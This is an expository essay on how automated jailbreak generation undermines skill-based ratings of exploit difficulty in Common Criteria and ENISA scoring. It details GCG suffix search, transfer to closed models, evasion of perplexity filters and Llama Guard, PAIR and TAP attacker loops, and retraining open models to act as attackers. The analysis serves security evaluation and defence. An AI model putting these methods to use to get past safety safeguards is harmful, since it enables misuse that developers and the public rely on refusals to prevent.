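# How Automated Attack Generation Erodes Expertise-Based Estimates of Exploit Difficulty

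## How security evaluators rate the skill an attack needs

Security evaluators look for weaknesses in a product before hostile attackers find them, usually for the maker, a large buyer or a certifying authority. When they find a weakness, they must decide how much it matters, and that decision has long depended in good part on how skilled someone would have to be to exploit it. An attacker-skill rating estimates that expertise, and evaluators treat the estimate as a measure of the attack's difficulty. The practice developed around chips, operating systems and networks, and has since spread to AI models. It works as long as attackers need the skill themselves, which is less certain now that programs can search for attacks, language models can write them, and other people can download them as finished tools.

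An exploit is code, or a procedure, that turns a software flaw into a working attack, and many flaws never get one. A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI model give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, classifies jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker is a user of the model and needs only the ability to send it messages. Red teaming means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. For AI systems, NIST extends the term to cover risks of misuse as well as flaws.

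Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. A white-box attack uses the target's internals, which for a language model are mainly its parameters, the numbers set by training. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the target's responses. NIST defines the terms somewhat more broadly. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the training data and architecture, a black-box attacker has little or none, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. White-box testing assumes a very strong attacker, so it examines the worst case. Black-box attacks are the most practical because attackers can use the same interface as ordinary customers.

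Evaluators ask who could carry out an attack as well as whether it works, because enough effort can break nearly any system. If extracting a chip's key takes a specialist a month and a €300,000 ion-beam machine, the chip may still be secure enough for a bus pass. A manufacturer with limited staff would rather fix a flaw that an amateur can exploit. Severity scores, such as CVSS for software flaws and the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale for jailbreaks, support the same kind of triage.

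### The attack-potential method

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. A laboratory attacks the product, and the certificate records how strong an attacker the product withstood, on a scale from Basic through Enhanced-Basic and Moderate to High. Common Criteria (2022) calls this strength attack potential and describes it as a function of expertise, resources and motivation. The scoring table omits motivation because it is hard to turn into a probability except at the extremes.

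Smartcards, such as the chips in passports and SIM cards, have their own version of the method. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, issued the current European text, *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), in February 2025. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) made it binding for certifications that begin on or after 29 December 2025. Evaluators give points for each thing the attacker needs, and more points mean a harder attack.

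Elapsed time ranges from under an hour to over a month. Evaluators may use an extra step, for attacks of more than four months, only when measurements justify the extrapolation. They score the time the attack would take rather than the time they spent on it, which is seldom more than three months. Knowledge of the product ranges from public information to design secrets that only a few of the developer's staff can reach. Access is the number of cards an attacker needs, because some attacks destroy the chip and others succeed only occasionally. Equipment with a purchase price of up to €10,000 is standard, up to €200,000 specialized, and above that bespoke. Another row covers special test samples, such as cards whose secret key the evaluator already knows.

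That leaves expertise, which has three main levels:

- A layman has no particular expertise.
- A proficient attacker can follow procedures that someone else has developed, changing settings where the instructions explain how, and has basic knowledge of the algorithms and hardware involved. Enough practice to run off-the-shelf tools from their manuals also qualifies.
- An expert has deep knowledge of the field and can devise new attacks, build one from a newly published paper, or rework a complex known attack for a new target or a new defence. Skill with equipment that no manual can teach also qualifies.

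There is a fourth level for attacks that need experts in two or more strictly different fields, say cryptography and hardware manipulation.

ENISA expects an expert to innovate and adapt, and a proficient attacker only to change the settings that the manual describes. The required skill therefore depends on the form in which an attack becomes public. If only a research paper exists, the next attacker still has to be an expert, since turning a paper into a working attack is expert work by definition. A detailed procedure lowers the requirement to proficient, at least if the steps are not too complex to carry out, and a push-button tool lowers it to layman. Anything that turns a paper into such a tool, including a graduate student or a language model, lowers the requirement by two levels even though the attack itself is not new.

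Common Criteria's general method acknowledges part of this problem. It warns that the factors can stand in for one another, so expertise or equipment may replace time. It also notes that a lack of expertise normally limits what equipment an attacker can use, but not when other people share easy-to-use tools for free on the internet. One of its examples is an attack that needs no skill. A terminal accepts numeric passcodes of at least four digits and allows five guesses every five minutes. In the worst case there are 5,026 possible codes, so an attacker finds the right one after about 42 hours on average. The guessing takes only time, so a layman with ordinary equipment can do it, and so can a machine. The attack scores 1 point, which is below even the Basic level.

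The point values are conventions. Common Criteria states that they are "not mathematically proven" and that evaluators may need to adjust them for different technologies.

### Rating the discovery and the repetition separately

The general method gives an attack one score, while the smartcard version gives it separate scores for identification and exploitation. Identification is the effort to create the attack and demonstrate that it works on the product. Exploitation is the effort to repeat it on another copy of the same product. ENISA's reason for separating them is that people who rely on a certificate need to know how much effort an attack takes after, for example, someone has published a script for it on the internet.

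Evaluators assume that identification ends with a script, a step-by-step description of the attack, which a different person then uses for exploitation. The second attacker doesn't have to search for the right moment to disturb the chip, or work out its internal design from its power consumption, because the script includes this information. In the extreme case where every card of a type shares one master key and the first attacker extracts it, exploitation earns no points because the script contains the key.

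From here on, finding effort means the work needed to discover an attack and show that it works, and use effort means the work needed to repeat it once instructions or a tool exist. These closely match identification and exploitation.

A technique developed against one card often works against others, so evaluators must decide whether to count the development effort again. Under ENISA's rule, development time and expertise count only until a date that the certification body sets and the European scheme harmonises. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020), an earlier text in the same line, explains the cutoff by saying that the attack is "mature" by then. Effort spent fitting the technique to a new card still counts after that date.

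This rule is sensible, but a committee chooses the date rather than measuring it, so it can lag. Ruiz Gualda (2009), in *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*, put the real world two steps ahead of the Common Criteria. The same slides cited a provision that, at the lowest levels of testing, evaluators did not have to consider knowledge from specific conference proceedings or detailed university theses. That may have been reasonable for a casual attacker in 2009, but it is hard to defend for one who can ask a language model to summarise the literature.

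To see how the points change, suppose a researcher attacks a transit card using only public information and a handful of cards, so knowledge and access score zero throughout. Finding the attack takes an expert more than a month with specialized equipment. Repeating it from the notes takes a proficient person a few days with similar equipment. After someone releases a tool, a proficient person can confirm within a day, on standard equipment, that the attack works on this card, and a layman can then repeat it in under an hour.

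| | Finding, before | Use, before | Finding, with the tool | Use, with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Expertise | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Equipment | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Subtotal | 13 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

The totals are 23 before the tool and 6 after it. On ENISA's scale, 21 to 24 points means that the card resists attackers of Enhanced-Basic potential. A total of 0 to 15 means "No rating", so the unchanged card can no longer claim to resist even a Basic attacker. Under the European Commission's regulation, a shift in the threat environment can require a new assessment of an unchanged product, and the certification body should withdraw the certificate if the product fails.

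Of the 17 points lost, 8 come from time, 5 from expertise and 4 from equipment. So even under a method known for rating skill, an attack can become much easier mainly because it takes less time.

Adding the two scores also obscures which phase the tool made easier. If the tool had helped only with finding the attack, the total would have been 4 plus 10, or 14. If it had helped only with using the attack, the total would have been 13 plus 2, or 15. Both totals fall under "No rating", but in the first case many proficient people can find the attack, and each still needs days and costly equipment every time they use it. In the second case, finding the attack still takes an expert, but everyone else can then repeat it within hours. ENISA scores the phases separately and then adds the scores, reasoning that both phases together make up the complete attack.

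### Carrying the method over to software and AI

The smartcard scoring tables are designed for small physical objects, but evaluators also use them for other products because few accepted alternatives exist. *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026) lists the difficulties this causes. GlobalPlatform is an industry association for secure chips and devices, and O'Donoghue chairs its group on attacks. For connected devices, remote attacks matter far more than physical ones, so the number of destroyed samples is irrelevant. Makers also patch these devices regularly, and serious attacks usually chain several flaws together, which the method hardly takes into account. O'Donoghue's example is an attack on the protected area of a phone processor that needed four separate vulnerabilities. Each one alone scored only 6 to 8 points for identification, which looks easy,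 yet successful remote attacks of this kind are rare in the field.

In the same slides, O'Donoghue lists agentic AI (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) as a "new topic" under the time needed to find a vulnerability and build an exploit, but attaches no points to it.

Suppose that experts from different fields spend six weeks on ordinary computers and produce a jailbreak prompt that anyone can paste into a chat window. Under the smartcard tables, finding the jailbreak scores 5 points for time, 7 for multiple experts and 1 for standard equipment, while using it scores 2 points for the computer. The total is 15, which means "No rating", despite the expertise needed to find the jailbreak. The general Common Criteria table, which does not score repetition separately, also gives 15 points (7 for time and 8 for expertise), but on its scale 15 points means that the target still resists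 an Enhanced-Basic attacker. The two tables agree about the transit card before the tool, since the general table gives 17 points if the whole attack fits within two months, which again means Enhanced-Basic resistance. They disagree on attacks that are hard to find but trivial to repeat, as jailbreaks often are. For anyone worried about wide misuse, the smartcard result seems more useful.

People have already begun to rate attacks on AI this way. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) scores attacks on AI assistants by equipment, expertise, elapsed time and how much the victim has to do. It places doctoral-level AI skills near the difficult end of the expertise scale. *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), a talk at the International Common Criteria Conference, announced an approved project for a formal standard, ISO/IEC 25959, on applying attack potential to deep learning. Eight national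 standards bodies support the project.

Some would drop the skill factor. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, compares a rating method that counts the attacker's skill with CVSS, which does not. It raises the argument that knowledge is no longer an obstacle worth scoring, at least for some attacks, because so many exploits are now available and language models can explain so much. The resources an attack requires may matter more.

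A layman with a good language model is generally not in the same position as one with a tested, finished tool, because the first may not be able to tell a working exploit from one that only looks plausible. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI and the security of critical infrastructure, reports that language models and agents lower the expertise barrier at several stages of an attack, from reconnaissance to parts of exploit development. But the attacker still needs access to the target, a way to check that the attack works, and judgement during the operation. To attack an industrial control system, they must also understand the protocols, the physical process and the engineering of the particular site.

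### Cost per attacker

Points are awkward to reason with, because nobody knows what one point is worth. A simple cost formula makes the structure easier to see:

cost per attacker = finding cost ÷ number of users + use cost

"Users" here means everyone who uses the same finding, and cost includes all spending, such as labour, computing, equipment and fees. A single attacker who shares nothing pays the whole finding cost. If a thousand people use one published attack, each bears a thousandth of that cost on average, though in practice the discoverer usually pays everything and the rest pay nothing. ENISA's total, which adds the finding cost to the cost of use, corresponds to one user. The rule about mature attacks has the effect of dividing the development part of the finding cost among a very large number of users, regardless of how many there are.

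With invented figures, say €50,000 to find an attack and €200 to use it, the cost per attacker comes out as follows.

| | 1 user | 100 users | 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | €50,200 | €700 | €205 |
| Finding cost falls to €5,000 | €5,200 | €250 | €200.50 |
| Use cost falls to €20 | €50,020 | €520 | €25 |

People who say that automation makes attacks easier may mean any of three things, and the table shows how far apart these are.

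They may mean that it lowers the finding cost. With 10,000 users, a tenfold drop in that cost saves each of them only €4.50, so the drop matters most when few people share the result, as when a criminal group keeps its methods secret or a flaw is in software so obscure that nobody else would bother with it. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes the argument for the second case. Reverse engineering a program, building the exploit and checking it cost about the same however many people run the program, so attackers have concentrated on popular software, which brings the greatest return. If AI agents cut those fixed costs, the many small and badly maintained systems become worth attacking. (That paper divides the cost among potential victims rather than attackers, but the same reasoning applies.) Patches can lower the finding cost too. ICCC's *A New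 Way (Undiscovered) to Evaluate, Certify and Maintain Products*, another conference abstract, describes attackers who use AI to compare a patched program with the unpatched version in minutes and so discover new vulnerabilities.

Or they may mean that automation makes a known attack easier to carry out. In the table, this makes an enormous difference to the crowd but hardly helps the lone attacker. The evidence has to come from people or programs repeating a known attack. It should show whether a novice with the tool succeeds, how long it takes, and how often the instructions need repair for a slightly different target. An experiment in which a program discovers a new attack does not settle any of these questions or show that a novice could have run the program.

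The remaining possibility is that one finding spreads to more people. This requires only publication, not new research, and it moves the attacker from the left of the table to the right. How far the attacker moves depends on whether the attack works for other people against other targets, and on how long it keeps working. Smartcards are hard to update, so a published attack on one can stay useful for years. The operator of a hosted AI model can block a known jailbreak for every user at once, and publishing the jailbreak makes that more likely. ENISA calls its assumption of full sharing a worst case, because attackers seeking profit have little reason to give their script to rivals.

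## Gradient search for jailbreaks, and whether its results transfer

Until 2023, people wrote most working jailbreaks by hand, rewording a scenario until the model complied. Researchers had long since automated the equivalent attack on image classifiers, but their attempts on language models had mostly failed, even with full access to the parameters. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a search program that succeeded. The method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), leaves the forbidden request unchanged and searches for a short suffix to append to it. The suffix usually reads as gibberish.

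GCG is a clear early case of computing time replacing a jailbreak writer's ingenuity, though coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs) have since designed stronger search algorithms. Other researchers have rerun GCG often enough to show how well a suffix found on one model works on others, which largely determines how many attackers can use the same suffix.

### The objective

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The attacker picks an opening phrase in which the model agrees to the request and restates it. GCG then tries to make that phrase as probable as possible. If x is the whole input, including the suffix, and y₁ to yₘ are the tokens of the phrase, the search minimizes the loss

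L(x) = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Each term is the negative logarithm of one token's probability, given everything before it, so an unlikely token adds a lot to the loss and a near-certain one adds almost nothing. With natural logarithms, a first word of agreement with a probability of one in a thousand adds 6.9. Once its probability reaches 90%, it adds only 0.1.

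GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model begin its response with a phrase restating the request. If the attacker targeted a complete harmful answer, they would have to choose that answer in advance, and the suffix would suit only that request. If they targeted a single word of agreement, a suffix could succeed by telling the model to forget the request and do something harmless. After the opening phrase, GCG relies on the model to continue as it began, which it often but not always does. A low loss therefore doesn't prove that a jailbreak worked, and Zou and colleagues still had to judge whether each response made a real attempt at the forbidden task.

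### The search

A gradient shows in which direction a small change to the input would reduce the loss fastest. Attackers of image classifiers can follow it directly because they can make a pixel 1% brighter, but attackers of language models have to replace whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, as in Meta's early Llama models, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token suffixes. Even testing every way of replacing just one token in a suffix would take 640,000 runs of the model.

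GCG uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist. Each step goes like this:

1. The program treats the choice of token at each position as if it could vary smoothly, and computes the gradient. This yields an estimate, for every token at every position, of how much the swap would lower the loss.
2. It keeps the 256 most promising tokens for each of the 20 positions, which makes 5,120 possible swaps.
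3. It draws 512 of these at random and runs the model on each one to measure the actual loss.
4. It makes the swap with the lowest loss.

Zou and colleagues ran 500 such steps. The measurements in step 3 are necessary because the gradient is accurate only for very small changes, and replacing a whole token is a large one. Some shortlisted swaps therefore make the result worse.

Most of GCG's method was not new. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, also used the gradient to shortlist token swaps and then checked them, but it chose one position in the suffix before looking for a swap, whereas GCG compares swaps at all positions. Zou and colleagues tested whether each method could make Vicuna-7B, an open model, output exact harmful strings, allowing both the same number of model runs. GCG succeeded on 88% of the strings and AutoPrompt on 25%. On Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG succeeded on 57% and AutoPrompt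 on 3%. Two other methods, which search in a continuous space and convert the result back into tokens, never produced the exact string.

A small extension lets the search produce a universal jailbreak, one suffix for many requests. The program adds up the losses for all the requests, each with its own agreeing phrase, and picks the swap that gives the lowest sum. It starts with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on all the current ones, which gave better results than starting with every request at once. The sum can also include losses from several models. This is simple when the models divide text into the same tokens, as relatives of Llama do. Otherwise the gradients refer to different vocabularies, and the program can't just add them.

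### What an attacker still needs

Zou and colleagues called their techniques straightforward and expected that any dedicated team would eventually have found them. That may be true, but other capable teams had tried and failed because they didn't know which of several minor design choices mattered. Developing the attack counts as expert work on ENISA's scale for smartcards.

Running the program is much easier. Zou and colleagues released their code, so the next attacker needs a graphics processor, an open model and enough programming skill to get the two working together. They enter their own request and perhaps change the number of steps. On the same scale, this takes only a proficient attacker, and copying a finished suffix from a web page takes even less skill.

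The program uses computing time in place of skill. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) report that GCG takes 513,000 model evaluations spread over two models, five to six orders of magnitude more than attacks on image classifiers. The number matches an attack for a single request that runs 500 steps on each model, with 512 candidate swaps and one gradient per step. For a suffix that has to cover 25 requests, the total could approach 13 million, since the program must try every candidate on every request. Jain and colleagues proposed defining a realistic attacker by the number of model evaluations they can run, whereas a smartcard evaluator would have asked about expertise.

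Some attacks still needed manual work. One member of Zou's team had 30 seconds per request to reword the readable part of the prompts that had failed against GPT-3.5 even with the suffixes, and simple changes got nearly all of them to work. One request to Claude 2 succeeded only after a preparatory word game. Neither trick requires much expertise, but the released program did not find them.

A defence can also restore some of the difficulty that GCG removed. GCG's suffixes are very improbable as text, and Jain and colleagues tested a filter that measures this improbability, known as perplexity. It caught at least 99% of the attacks. A stricter version, which examines the prompt ten tokens at a time, caught practically all of them but also flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts, which is too many for a commercial product that rejects whatever it flags. They then changed GCG's objective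 to favour readable text as well. At the strongest setting where the suffixes still had any effect, only 20% got past the stricter filter.

An attacker who can only run the released code cannot get past such a filter. Modifying the attack to evade it is expert work on ENISA's scale, so a simple filter can raise the skill requirement from proficient back to expert, at least until someone publishes a version that gets through.

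### From open models to closed ones

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on open models. When they ran a separate search for each of 100 requests, it succeeded on 99 with Vicuna-7B and 56 with Llama-2-7B-Chat. A single suffix optimized over 25 requests worked on 98% of 100 new requests with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat.

These rates matter less than they seem to, because anyone who holds a model's parameters can remove its refusals by training it a little further, as Jain and colleagues point out, and then doesn't need a jailbreak. Attackers can't retrain closed models, which companies offer only through a website or programming interface, but they can't run GCG on them either, because GCG needs the parameters to compute a gradient. So whether GCG makes attacks meaningfully easier depends mostly on transfer, meaning whether a suffix optimized on open models also works on a closed one.

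Zou and colleagues tested this on 388 harmful requests. They optimized suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna, and another suffix on both Vicuna and Guanaco, a second family of open models based on Llama.

| Requests that succeeded (%) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| With the better of two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
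| With the Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| With any of four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

In 2023, a single suffix worked on about a third of the requests to GPT-4, although the search that produced it had not used that model.

The bottom row is the most generous count, because a request is a success if any of the three short suffixes, or a long one made by joining them, gets through. This is a fair measure of an attacker who keeps a collection of suffixes and has time to try them all. But the suffixes tended to fail on the same requests. If the two short suffixes in the table and the joined one had failed independently on GPT-4, at least one would have worked on about 65% of the requests, but trying all four worked on 46.9%. The paper's text gives higher figures than the table for the GPT models, 87.9% and 53.6%. For PaLM-2, whose answers varied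 between tries, each attempt counted as a success if any of eight answers was harmful.

Transfer depended heavily on the source models. Adding Guanaco raised the success rate on Claude Instant 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% but slightly lowered it on GPT-4. Vicuna's developers had trained it on answers from ChatGPT. Research on image classifiers had already found that attacks transfer unusually well between a model and its imitations, and Zou and colleagues suspected that this explained part of their success with GPT-3.5. Transfer to closed models improved during the first half of a run and then declined, while the loss on the source models levelled off, apparently because the suffix had overfitted to them. An attacker therefore has to know when to stop the search, and can't tell when from the loss on the source models.

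### Later tests of the same suffixes

Jain and colleagues soon raised the first doubts about transfer. Their suffixes succeeded 79% and 96% of the time on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B, the models used in the search. On three other open models, the rates were 70% for Falcon-7B, 12% for MPT-7B and 4% for ChatGLM-6B. Zou and colleagues had earlier also found ChatGLM harder to attack than the rest, but had reported rates close to 100% on several other models outside their search, counting the best of three suffixes.

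In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) ran a broader test, on 13 open models, of whether a suffix optimized on one model can jailbreak others. They found that transfer was inconsistent and that the models differed significantly in how well they resisted the suffixes. "Universal" in the title means working across models. A suffix that doesn't transfer can still be universal in the narrower sense of working on many different requests to one model.

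I don't think... these results flatly contradict the 2023 figures.

Zou and colleagues optimized over several models at once, reported the best of a few suffixes, and attacked target models related to the ones they had optimized on. An attacker who does all this may get similar results, but a suffix optimized on a single model will often fail on an arbitrary other model.

### What makes a suffix transfer

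Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for measurable differences between suffixes that transfer and those that don't. For each of four small open models, they ran GCG on 100 harmful requests from 100 random starting points per request, producing 10,000 suffixes. They then tested each suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for, a total of 990,000 combinations per model.

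Their explanation builds on an earlier discovery about refusals. While a model processes text, it holds its intermediate results as long lists of numbers, its activations. Take the average activations for harmful requests, subtract the average for harmless ones, and the result is a direction in the space of activations. Adding this refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse harmful ones less often. For each suffix, Ball and colleagues measured the push away from refusal,

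push = a(request) · v − a(request + suffix) · v

where v is the refusal direction and a(…) stands for the activations at the end of the input. A large push means that the request, with the suffix attached, registers much less as something to refuse.

When the factors were analysed together, push was the strongest predictor of transfer on three of the four models and the second strongest on Vicuna. When push was analysed alone, an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 4 on Llama 3.2 and by about 35 on Llama 2. Similarity of meaning between the old request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a suffix published for a mild request is useless for a serious one.

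This knowledge helps an attacker only a little. When Ball and colleagues rewarded push in GCG's objective, the success rate on Llama 3.2 over 20 requests rose from 1.4% to at most 2.1%. An attacker also can't measure push inside a closed model. The low rates also show that a suffix made for one request seldom works on others, at least on this model. Suffixes that Zou and colleagues optimized over 25 requests did far better, though on different models.

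The easiest model to jailbreak is apparently not the best one for developing attacks that transfer. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, which was harder to jailbreak than Qwen 2.5, worked on Qwen more often than Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama. Transfer from Qwen to Llama was so rare that the statistical analysis found no significant predictors. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) reports a similar pattern for RefDiv, a different automated attack. RefDiv had more difficulty with Llama 3.1 8B than with Qwen 3 8B or Mistral 7B, but the prompts it made on Llama transferred best, on average, to closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

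### Transfer of attacks that people wrote

The largest body of evidence for this lopsidedness comes from a competition for human attackers, which the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and government institutes. Participants attempted indirect prompt injections, in which the attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent reads while it works for someone else. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, but the question of transfer is the same. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

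The competition's benchmark contains 276 successful attacks on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model from Alibaba, and Gray Swan has published 95 of them. The published attacks are described as those that failed on every closed model, and were presumably chosen because publishing them does little harm. Since they were selected for not transferring, they don't show how often attacks on Qwen transfer, or that attacks on open models are no threat to closed ones.

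The full benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks gives a better answer. Dziemian and colleagues reran them against every model, omitting attacks on screens for models that can't process images. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% worked on the more vulnerable models. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Forty-four is a small sample, but across the whole table, attacks transferred more often from robust models to vulnerable ones than the reverse.

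| | Success on rerun |
|---|---|
| Attacks on Qwen3 VL, tried on Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% |
| Attacks on Qwen3 VL, tried on more vulnerable models | 25–64% |
| Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, tried on all other models | 44–81% |

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack must exploit something basic about how models follow instructions to beat strong safety training, and that other models share this weakness. Simpler tricks can work on weak models. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. The rates are also rough, because the organizers ran each attack only once per model, and many attacks failed when repeated on the model they had originally beaten. The organizers had also asked for outside filters to be switched off, so a commercial product might block some of the attacks that succeeded here.

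Some of the attacks needed hardly any adaptation. The largest family was 63 nearly identical texts from one participant, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Once somebody has written such a template, the next attacker only has to change a sentence or a few words.

Similar evidence exists for jailbreaks proper. One researcher reported in 2026 that a single jailbreak written in ordinary language had worked on three of the four frontier models of September 2025, without being tuned for any of them. One prompt that happened to work well can't establish how often jailbreaks transfer, but it does show that the weak transfer of GCG's gibberish doesn't predict how jailbreaks in general behave.

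### What transfer means for a skill rating

A layman can paste in a suffix that works on most requests, but if it works on only one, anyone who wants something different has to run the search again, which takes a proficient person with a graphics processor. ENISA's smartcard table separates these two users by only 2 points, which seems too small a difference when one group is a few thousand potential attackers and the other is practically everyone. Before deciding which kind of user to assume, an evaluator should test the jailbreak on requests that its author never tried.

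Transfer between models bears more on the access an attacker needs. A company with a closed model can count its secret parameters as an obstacle only to the extent that attacks developed on open models fail against it. Suffixes from a weak, unrelated open model will probably fail, which proves little, so tests should also include suffixes from robust models and from close relatives of the target. Transfer also matters for companies with weaker models. Finding an attack on Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have taken considerable effort, given a success rate of 0.5% over 12,000 attempts, but many of the attacks participants found also work on other models, so attacking a weaker model can take no more skill than copying one of them.

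An attacking program may transfer to new models even when a particular attack text does not. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), a language model trained to write prompt injections against one frontier model also succeeded against others without further training. An attacker with such a program doesn't need old attacks to keep working, because the program can write new ones. But results from trained attackers are harder to compare across target models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores from Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, and warns that they should be compared between models with caution because Shade's training used Claude models. A low success rate against a non-Claude model could mean that the model is robust, or only that Shade's training did not carry over.

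An attack that works on one version of a model may fail on the next. Zou and colleagues told the affected companies about their suffixes before publication and expected the published examples to stop working. In the prompt-injection benchmark, 45% of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison makes the older model look slightly worse than it should, because people had already used 344 of the attacks to break it. Even if all 344 worked again, about 37% of the remaining attacks would still have worked on it.

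An update like this stops many old attacks from working but doesn't make new ones any harder to find. Someone who only copies suffixes has to wait for a new one to appear. Someone who has the search program and suitable open models can run the search again, using roughly as much computing time as before. A skill rating for a hosted model should therefore name the version that the evaluators tested and the date. Developers of open models, however, can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so a suffix that works on one of those copies will keep working.

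## Language models that jailbreak other models

GCG needs a model's parameters, and its suffixes are gibberish that a simple filter can catch. In late 2023, two teams published black-box attacks that avoid both problems by having one language model, the attacker model, write jailbreaks for another, the target. The jailbreaks are in ordinary sentences, and the attacker model keeps rewriting them until the target complies. The person running the attack doesn't need to be good at jailbreaking, but the attack still requires an attacker model that is, and models differ widely in that ability.

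### The loop in PAIR and TAP

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). A person supplies a forbidden request, and the program repeats four steps:

1. The attacker model writes a prompt meant to obtain the forbidden answer.
2. The target answers. It sees only this prompt, not the earlier attempts.
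3. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether the answer counts as a jailbreak.
4. If it doesn't, the attacker model gets the prompt, the answer and the verdict, notes what to improve, and writes a new prompt.

Chao and colleagues found that many short conversations work better than one long one. PAIR therefore runs 30 conversations at once with up to three attempts in each, so it uses at most 90 queries per request, compared with about 256,000 for GCG. On the open model Vicuna, a successful search took 34 seconds on average and cost less than three US cents.

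*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduces Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which turns the loop into a branching search. In each round, the attacker model writes four variations of every surviving prompt. An evaluator model discards those that have drifted from the original request, the target answers the rest, and the program keeps the ten prompts with the best-scoring answers. TAP succeeded on 84% of requests against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 48% without branching. Without the check for drift, it succeeded on 72% and needed more than twice as many queries.

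Mehrotra and colleagues ran both programs on the same 50 requests, with Vicuna-13B as the attacker model and GPT-4 as the judge.

| Target | PAIR | TAP | Average queries, TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 94% | 98% | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 94% | 16 |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 90% | 29 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 60% | 116 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 4% | 66 |

These percentages are attack success rates, the share of requests for which the judge accepted at least one answer. They ranged from nearly 0% to nearly 100% with the same program and attacker model.

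Mehrotra and colleagues also put the safeguard classifier Llama Guard, a separate model that blocks harmful text, between the attacker and the target. TAP still succeeded on 96% of requests to GPT-4o, but it needed 50 queries instead of 16. Llama Guard missed 47% of jailbreaks in a test by Chao and colleagues, so a better classifier might have hindered TAP more.

### Which skills the loop replaces

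Someone who jailbreaks a model by hand has to be persuasive, know which tricks have worked before, and keep going after dozens of refusals. The program does all of this instead. Persistence is the easiest part to automate, because a loop can keep retrying after each refusal.

In PAIR, at least, people still supplied the knowledge of tricks. Chao and colleagues wrote three sets of instructions for the attacker model, based on logical argument, appeals to authority and role-play, with examples and explanations of why each might work. They had to do this only once, so the effort of finding tricks is spread across later users.

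Mehrotra and colleagues claim that people with no understanding of language models can use automated attacks. This seems right for a finished tool, although, as with GCG, someone proficient has to get the program and the models working together. The user also has to choose the goal and judge whether the answer is good. Checking a chemical procedure, for example, takes knowledge of chemistry, which the loop doesn't supply.

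Safety-trained models often refuse to write jailbreaks, so the user needs an attacker model that will cooperate. Early experiments used models with little safety training, such as Vicuna, which limited how capable the attacker could be.

### The capability gap

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) removed that limit by retraining 22 open models on about 1,500 harmful examples until they stopped refusing. They tested these attackers on 29 target models, including closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in more than 600 attacker-target pairs. Each attacker ran PAIR and TAP, as well as PAP, which rewrites the request using persuasion techniques, and Crescendo, which escalates over several messages. The requests were the first 50 in HarmBench, a standard test set. An attack could make up to 25 attempts per request,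 and a separate judge graded every answer afterwards.

Panfilov and colleagues measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. They found three trends:

- An attacker's success rate, averaged over all targets, rises almost in a straight line with its score.
- A target becomes much harder to break once its score exceeds the attacker's.
- Scores on the social-science parts of the exam, such as psychology, predict an attacker's success better than scores in science and engineering.

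The last trend may mean that good attackers understand people, or at least text written by people. It is only a correlation, and a multiple-choice exam doesn't measure persuasion directly.

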